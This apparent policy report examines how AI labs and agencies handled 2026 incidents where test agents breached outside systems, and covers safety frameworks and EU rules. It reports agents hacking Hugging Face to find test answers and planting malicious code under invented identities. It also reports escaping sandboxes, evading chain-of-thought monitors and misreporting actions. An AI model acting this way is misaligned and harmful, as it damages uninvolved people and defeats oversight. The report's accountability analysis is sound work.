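The precedent supports publishing deadlines and the list of possible outcomes more than it supports publishing a threshold. A company knows a product's key length from its design, but it has to test an AI model to learn how well the model can attack a network, and the result varies with the tools and time the testers allow. A public threshold for AI would therefore have to be either vague or easy to game. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days, however, does not help an attacker. Keeping outcomes secret also protects little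 when a restricted model is already on the market, because its users notice within hours that it is gone.

Written reasons are the hardest thing to decide whether to publish. A statement such as "Testers bypassed the cyber safeguards, and access stays limited until a retest" would let customers plan and would not reveal the method, but it might encourage attackers to look for the same weakness. That risk is small during a staged release, when few people have the model.

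Some checking can also happen without publication. The NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors. This would take extra time and money, but someone outside the NSA could then catch a mistake without revealing the tests to attackers.

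In August, a White House official said that the government would not necessarily publish information just because it was unclassified, according to Axios reporting in tportal. The risk of helping attackers may justify keeping the benchmarks secret, but the official did not explain why the framework's unclassified parts should also be secret.

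## When the test itself caused harm: who was told, and how late

Several times in the spring and summer of 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were testing or training acted on real websites and networks whose owners had not agreed to take part. These incidents weaken the case for secrecy about tests, which officials can defend as long as the tests stay inside the laboratory.

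Five dates show how each organisation handled the aftermath: when the model first acted, when somebody noticed, and when the victim, a government and the public each found out. A company that learns of a break-in within a day can cancel a stolen password before anyone else uses it, but if it learns three months later, it may already have deleted the logs that would show what the intruder looked at.

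### UK AISI's own incident

According to UK AISI's own incident report, the 19 unauthorized actions in its July evaluation took place between the 25th and 28th, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused.

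On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found the proposed code change, declared an incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the project. They worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The institute published its account on 4 August, the same day Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

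| Event | Date | Days after first act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 25 July | 0 |
| Detection | 28 July | 3 |
| Notice to victims | GitHub by 4 August; exact date unknown | 3 to 10 |
| Notice to a government | The institute is part of one; any other notice unknown | – |
| Publication | 4 August | 10 |

The institute mostly blamed its own choices. It had given the agents open internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

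It is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during an evaluation, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. At publication it was still working out the scope of an outside review with METR, the Berkeley non-profit.

This response is quick and candid compared with the other cases. But until METR reports, the institute that ran the test is also the one that rated the incident, designed the fix and judged whether it was good enough, an arrangement outsiders would not accept from a developer.

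### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models looked for the test answers in Hugging Face's systems and compromised part of its production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when its staff had seen part of the problem:

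- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a server meant for software packages, and reaching the internet without permission. This was about 46 days before the breach.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, six days before, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

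Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Better detection alone might not have prevented the breach, because staff noticed something each time but had no escalation path for such behaviour.

OpenAI handled the flaw in the server software much better, reporting it to JFrog, the software's developer, on 6 July, a day after discovering the compromise. Security teams have long had a custom of reporting flaws to software makers, but they had no comparable custom for an agent that was looking for ways out of its test.

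Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It published a notice on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own network started the investigation that led the company to its agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

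| Event | Date | Days after first act |
|---|---|---|
| First compromise of production systems | 11 July | 0 |
| Detection by Hugging Face | By 16 July | At most 5 |
| Detection by OpenAI | Alert on 19 July; link to the breach on 20 July | 8 to 9 |
| OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 |
| Notice to a government | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; any notice by OpenAI unknown | At most 5 |
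| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 5 and 10 |

Counting from 11 July favors OpenAI, because an agent in an unrelated training run had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face login token on 13 May. That was 68 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the breach. Agents used more such tokens on 26 May, though OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July breach.

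In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, but gave no dates for those notices.

Outside reviewers did not examine the missed warnings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period began the day the evaluations resumed and ended a week before OpenAI notified the victim. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents worked together. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of its decisions in May and June and of how it handled notification.

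OpenAI has since changed its escalation rules. Automated monitors read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The expectation to pause is probably the most valuable change, because on 27 June people looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if so, the warning would have helped only if the responders had acted on it. The company is also drawing up a protocol that will settle who decides whether to pause a test or notify affected parties "where appropriate", but the published outline sets no time limit for notifying them.

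### Anthropic's three organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

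| Event | Date | Days after first act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | April; exact date unknown | 0 |
| Detection | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to victims | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to a government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | 30 July | 91 to 120 |

If the earliest breach was in April, the public heard of it between 91 and 120 days later. Anthropic may not have known about it for all that time. If it found the breaches in late July while checking old tests, it published within days but had failed to monitor its tests for months. If it found them in April, its monitoring worked but it was very slow to disclose them. These failures would call for different remedies, so an incident report should give the date of detection as well as the date of the breach.

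### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. He co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but his count matches the dates.

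| Event | Date | Days after first act |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 18 June | 0 |
| Detection by OpenAI | August; exact date unknown | 44 to 74 |
| Notice to the government, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
| Publication | Unknown | Unknown |

The most important date for the Australian parliamentary hearing on the breach is the day in August when OpenAI found out. The company took between 10 days (if it found out on 31 August) and 40 days (if it found out on 1 August) to tell the government. Working out which files an agent opened could take 10 days, but a 40-day delay would be much harder to justify, since a company can send a first notice before it finishes investigating.

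OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack, was investigating it and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long. In an earlier incident, an internal model posted its benchmark results on GitHub against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed this at least 10 weeks after it happened.

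These three incidents are a reason not to assume that a developer will respond as quickly when nobody outside the company knows about a problem as when someone does. They are weak evidence of a motive, because there are only three and all are from one company. The Hugging Face breach was also the most serious that OpenAI had found, which by itself would explain a faster response.

### What set the dates

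As far as the published accounts show, no legal deadline for AI incidents set any of these dates. The institute chose when to publish, and Hugging Face's notice and its contact with OpenAI helped establish who had attacked it. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the breach would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

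On 16 October, after all four incidents, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target.

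The definition is usefully broad. The operator's rules may be implicit, so UK AISI's incident would count even though nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. An incident also counts if it affects nobody outside the organisation, so OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that someone had taken control of its internal server would probably have qualified, six days before the breach of Hugging Face. If the guidance had existed and OpenAI had followed it, the government could have known about the problem in time to ask whether the tests should resume.

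But an action has to be "significant", and the agencies leave a common severity scale for future work, so for now each organisation has to decide what qualifies. The agencies also exclude actions caused by an attacker's instructions hidden in something the agent reads, because they treat the agent as instructed, even though a victim would still need warning.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask organisations to meet any existing legal duties after an incident, voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI (the renamed CAISI) and the NSA, and tell the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate. Another of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. Because notice to the government is voluntary, there is no penalty for silence. Parnes argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously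 exposed. That seems a fair criticism of what the guidance can compel, though an organisation that followed it in good faith would warn victims.

The guidance does at least draw on the centre's own experience running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under one of the practices, operators set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's public notice and the two companies comparing their evidence.

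### Why ordinary incident response fits agents badly

In November, NIST published a report on a workshop it had held on 14 May, before any of the four incidents became public. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's notice announcing the report. They discussed how organisations should handle attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

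NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse: information sharing, which is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge; incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated public authority; and incident response. OpenAI shared a great deal of information in its technical report, but the report came six weeks after the breach, too late to do the job of a formal notice.

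ExecutiveGov reports that detection was the first of three main difficulties participants identified in applying ordinary incident response to agents. Security tools usually monitor network traffic, individual machines and user accounts, and may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent exceeding its permissions. Participants recommended also recording the model's reasoning and actions.

The summer's incidents partly support them. Ordinary security tools raised the alarm at both UK AISI and OpenAI, but only after the agents had been acting on other people's systems for days. OpenAI's 27 June alert also shows the limits of a network alarm. Responders learned from it that something was scanning the network, but they could explain that as part of a cyber evaluation, which is supposed to involve hacking.

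Agents are also harder to contain. When an attacker takes over a computer, responders can often disconnect it. An agent may be using several tools and online services at once, so it can stay active elsewhere after one machine is disconnected. The workshop report therefore suggests revoking the agent's credentials and limiting what it is authorized to do.

During OpenAI's clean-up, in the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but another version turned up on 29 July. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants warned that an agent may act faster than people can respond.

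The third difficulty is reproducing an incident afterwards, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions. In UK AISI's tests, ten of the 122 runs went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorized actions came from a single run, so the other nine must have been among Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the Mythos 5 test once would see nothing wrong about four times in five. This assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. A fresh test would not contain those accounts, so the behaviour might appear less often.

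Investigators therefore need the original records. But the prompts, outputs and logs that explain an incident may also contain sensitive information. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving the records and protecting that information. In the Medicare case, for example, the log of which files the agent opened might also include some of their contents.

### What contracts lack

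An organisation that uses an AI agent often depends on others to investigate an incident. The model's developer, the cloud provider or a reseller may hold the technical records and be the only one able to fix the problem. Buying through an intermediary can make those records even harder to get. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include notification clauses, audit rights, clear lines of communication between suppliers and commitments to preserve evidence.

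Such clauses would help customers. A hospital could require the supplier of its scheduling agent to report any unauthorized action within 24 hours and keep the logs for a year. If the supplier failed to do so, the hospital could sue for breach of contract, a more definite consequence than anything in the October guidance.

They would do much less for the victims in these four cases. The person who refused the malicious code had no contract with UK AISI about its tests. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the two companies would have had little reason to mention OpenAI's experiments in a contract about hosting data. Since a tester cannot know in advance whose systems an agent will reach, it cannot sign a notification clause with each possible victim. Only a general rule, or a public promise by the tester, could cover them all.

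### The revision of SP 800-61

NIST's main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, first appeared in 2004 and reached its third revision in 2025, according to Nelson (2026), *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation from the workshop. Organisations of all kinds use the guide, but it covers only cybersecurity incidents. The report quoted by MeriTalk warns that the usual sequence of steps "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply it to AI.

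NIST is now considering a new version in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm, even when the system is technically secure. The plan also included a separate document on agents that exceed their task during training or evaluation, a subject the October guidance covers.

The four cases belong mainly in Part B, because the agents caused the harm and nobody had hacked them. Hugging Face would still need the ordinary cybersecurity guide, since from its side this was a break-in like any other. A guide written only for the target would cover how Hugging Face could recover, but not whom OpenAI should warn.

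Part B is the less certain of the two. In May, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, another workshop presentation, listed recommendations on misuse and malfunction as one of the agency's first two planned workstreams. By November, MeriTalk described Part B only as "possible". NIST has set no deadline for either part, and 13 years passed between the guide's second and third revisions.

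## What developers' own rules required: GPT-6 Astra and the pauses of 2026

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lets each organisation decide when an incident is serious enough to act on. Many large developers had already written their own rules for what to do when a model turns out to be dangerously capable. In August and September 2026 OpenAI applied the strictest part of its rules for the first time, to a model called GPT-6 Astra.

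### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks. It usually names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It also describes tests for that capability and the measures the developer promises to take once a model crosses the threshold. The threshold serves as a severity rating set in advance, and the measures serve as containment and remediation.

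METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve had safeguards for released models, but only nine had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. Amazon and xAI were among those that had conditions for stopping a release but not development. This omission matters if a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they breached Hugging Face.

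OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules that applied to Astra. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Its aim is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase the danger from an existing route to such harm, and must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It rates a model Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent, and must then have safeguards during development as well.

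OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and write up the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests. A separate report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the defences against each and the risk that remains. The group uses it to recommend a release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

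This escalation path is more explicit than anything in the companies' 2025 accounts or the executive order, but it runs entirely inside OpenAI. Outside testers take part if the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available. If an outsider reports a weakness, the most relevant provision is OpenAI's promise to check any "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are failing and to review whether they are sufficient, with no deadline for doing either.

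### From suspicion to release

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and write working exploits for them across many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

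On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

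On 18 August a significant number of projects were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. (Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.)

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

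Specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

The release began on 3 September. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

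### What "halt" meant in practice

The framework's one instruction for a model with Critical cyber capabilities is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

OpenAI stopped only the Astra development that fell short of its new requirements. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

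Whether this broke the rule depends on how one reads it. OpenAI can argue that the halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that in early August it merely could not rule this out. It can also argue that it had specified the stricter standards by the time it designated Astra, so it had no reason left to halt. Both arguments fit the wording, but they also mean that OpenAI controls when the duty starts (by designating a model) and when it ends (by declaring its standards adequate). The framework sets no time limit for getting from a suspicion to a designation. OpenAI took 25 days, and by then the safeguards were ready, so the designation did not lead to a halt.

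A complete halt might have been a mistake anyway, because OpenAI had to run Astra to find out how capable it was and whether the new safeguards worked. A better rule would explicitly exempt that testing and stop everything else.

The lack of a published Critical standard is harder to defend. An appendix to the framework lists detailed security controls for High models but has no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as a future step, and it didn't mention a new version when it announced the designation two weeks later. OpenAI has described many of the measures it took for Astra, but it wrote the requirements while working on the model they were meant to govern.

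The condition for release is also vague. OpenAI must believe that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other filters behind the model's refusals. But nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% met a minimum set beforehand or whether OpenAI saw the result and decided it was good enough.

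One of the other defences had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway because, in OpenAI's other tests, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

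### UK AISI's result

One of those tests was a "honeypot" modelled on the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed a vulnerable server nearby that they were not allowed to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the server in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. UK AISI ran a different test before the release and got a much less reassuring result.

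The institute also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It wanted to see whether the model would leave the exercise and attack an open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because the malicious code reaches its victims through software they trust. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real systems.

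Astra, which OpenAI called its most aligned model to date, sometimes wrote malicious code and tried to get it accepted into a project. It invented identities to deceive the developers and made useful contributions first to win their trust. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests.

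The institute had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figures describe what the model tends to do without them. In normal use, OpenAI's monitoring might interrupt an attack. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. However, UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their scope.

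The AI Security Institute published the result on 28 September. The system card includes a summary of the same evaluation, so OpenAI had received at least some of the result by 3 September. The card gives lower figures, with Astra misbehaving in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the press coverage explains the difference between 12% and 29.2%. The institute may have added scenarios or counted attacks differently.

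The drop from 60 cases to 2 suggests that clear instructions prevent most of the behaviour. Such instructions are easy to give, but every user has to foresee what an agent might do. Before the July incident, UK AISI's own staff had not told their agents to leave real people alone.

OpenAI reports the findings and their limits but doesn't mention any change it made because of them. On 9 September it revised the card to add that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This caution fits UK AISI's result, but OpenAI doesn't say the result prompted the revision. It had also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, which it attributes to its experience running the model internally.

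OpenAI disclosed this finding promptly after receiving it, but there is no public sign that anyone rated its severity, fixed the weakness or retested the model. The framework did not clearly require any of these steps. It allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it follows instructions, because monitors would catch it if it didn't, or because it cannot access anything it could damage. UK AISI's result weakens the case that Astra follows instructions, and OpenAI's own tests weaken the case for monitoring. What the model can access depends largely on what customers connect it to.

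### What set off the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work several times between July and September, and each company made these decisions itself. OpenAI's announcements do not name the person who made its decisions, though under the framework the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

| What stopped | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | Resumed after two weeks, with stricter controls |
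| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security requirements, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Each project could resume once it met the requirements |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The breach and the concern about Astra | Restarted on 28 August under new requirements |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Followed its disclosure of three breaches | The training pause lasted several weeks |
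| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, announced by 25 September | An agent in training got onto the internet | Was to last until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI abandoned the planned release |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It is risky when the model is skilled at hacking, because many of the tasks involve running code and using tools. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped this training on its research computers and then decided, project by project, what could resume. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total but estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to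 run the monitored models.

The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent that should have been working offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

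If the alert was severe enough to trigger OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, staff stopped the run almost two hours late. OpenAI did detect the escape on the day it happened, which it had failed to do with the Medicare breach in June. Five days later, it disclosed both the escape and the wider pause. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

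Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A model trained to keep going may try to get around a missing permission instead of stopping.

This decision is the best evidence of voluntary restraint in this case. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a planned launch, with no known order from any government. Developers might be expected to resist giving up a launch, since it means selling less. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

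The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had found a similar tendency to exceed instructions in that model, and OpenAI released it anyway. The Free Press Journal reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. If OpenAI's standard is that a new model must not be worse than the last one, the outcome depends heavily on which tests it uses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's honeypot but worse on UK AISI's simulated attacks. It is unclear whether OpenAI had seen UK AISI's comparison with Sol before releasing GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's summary of UK AISI's findings doesn't include it.

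### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR lists the version in force in December 2025 among the policies that set conditions for halting both release and development. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

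A serious argument for this condition is that if one developer stops while others carry on, dangerous models arrive at nearly the same time anyway, and the most cautious company has less influence over them. But a company in a close race will seldom think it has a significant lead, so the condition removes the duty to pause when competition is strongest and the company is most tempted to cut corners.

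Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This pause was narrower than the one Anthropic had promised in its old policy, but it shows that a company can stop work without a binding promise to do so.

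### Do self-imposed rules bind?

OpenAI's framework had substance. The Critical threshold existed more than a year before Astra, and it gave staff who were worried about the model a definition to measure it against. OpenAI announced its suspicion the morning after reaching it, when the evidence was still preliminary. It then delayed its own research at considerable expense and sold a restricted version of its best product. If OpenAI had regarded the framework as publicity, it could have kept testing quietly until after the launch.

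But the timing suggests that the incidents did more than the written rules to prompt the pauses. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, and the September pause followed an escape. Neither was a response to a model crossing a threshold. Anthropic, which had weakened its pledge, also stopped some work that summer. Both companies had just broken into other people's systems, and both knew that the Commerce Department had forced a model off the market in June, so they might have done much the same without the frameworks.

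The framework only partly meets the four marks of an enforceable procedure. It contains a duty to act and names the chief executive as the authority, but he is also responsible for the revenue that a halt would cost. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical, and OpenAI itself chooses the "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for a breach. Some laws now require developers to publish such frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. An outside authority may therefore eventually be able to enforce some of these promises.

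OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, and announcing the change would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI would assess the risk itself, and being safer than a careless competitor is a low standard for a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own.

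## The EU AI Act: from a warning to a binding order

OpenAI itself decided when GPT-6 Astra was dangerous enough for the company's strictest rules to apply. A regulator can now overrule that kind of judgement for models on sale in the European Union. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Acting through its AI Office, it can investigate developers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce risks and fine them, as the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains.

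The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could harm public safety or the economy across the EU. A model normally falls into this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to EU Reporter (2025), developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply, so the Commission has less power over an older model such as Claude Opus 4 for now.

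### What the law requires of every such developer

Article 55 sets out continuing duties that apply even without a request from the Commission. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. The developer must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack, keep track of serious incidents, and report those incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

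The duty to mitigate applies no matter who found the weakness. If UK AISI shows that a model's safeguards fail and the failure creates a systemic risk, the developer breaks EU law by ignoring that risk. But Article 55 does not specify how quickly the developer must act or how much risk may remain, and the developer makes the first judgement on both.

The duty to report serious incidents is narrow because the Act defines them by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that a tester has demonstrated but nobody has used causes none of these, so the incident rule doesn't require the developer to report it.

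### What signatories of the Code promise

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but EU Reporter says it brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

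The Code defines "without undue delay" as a number of days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer need only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
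| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

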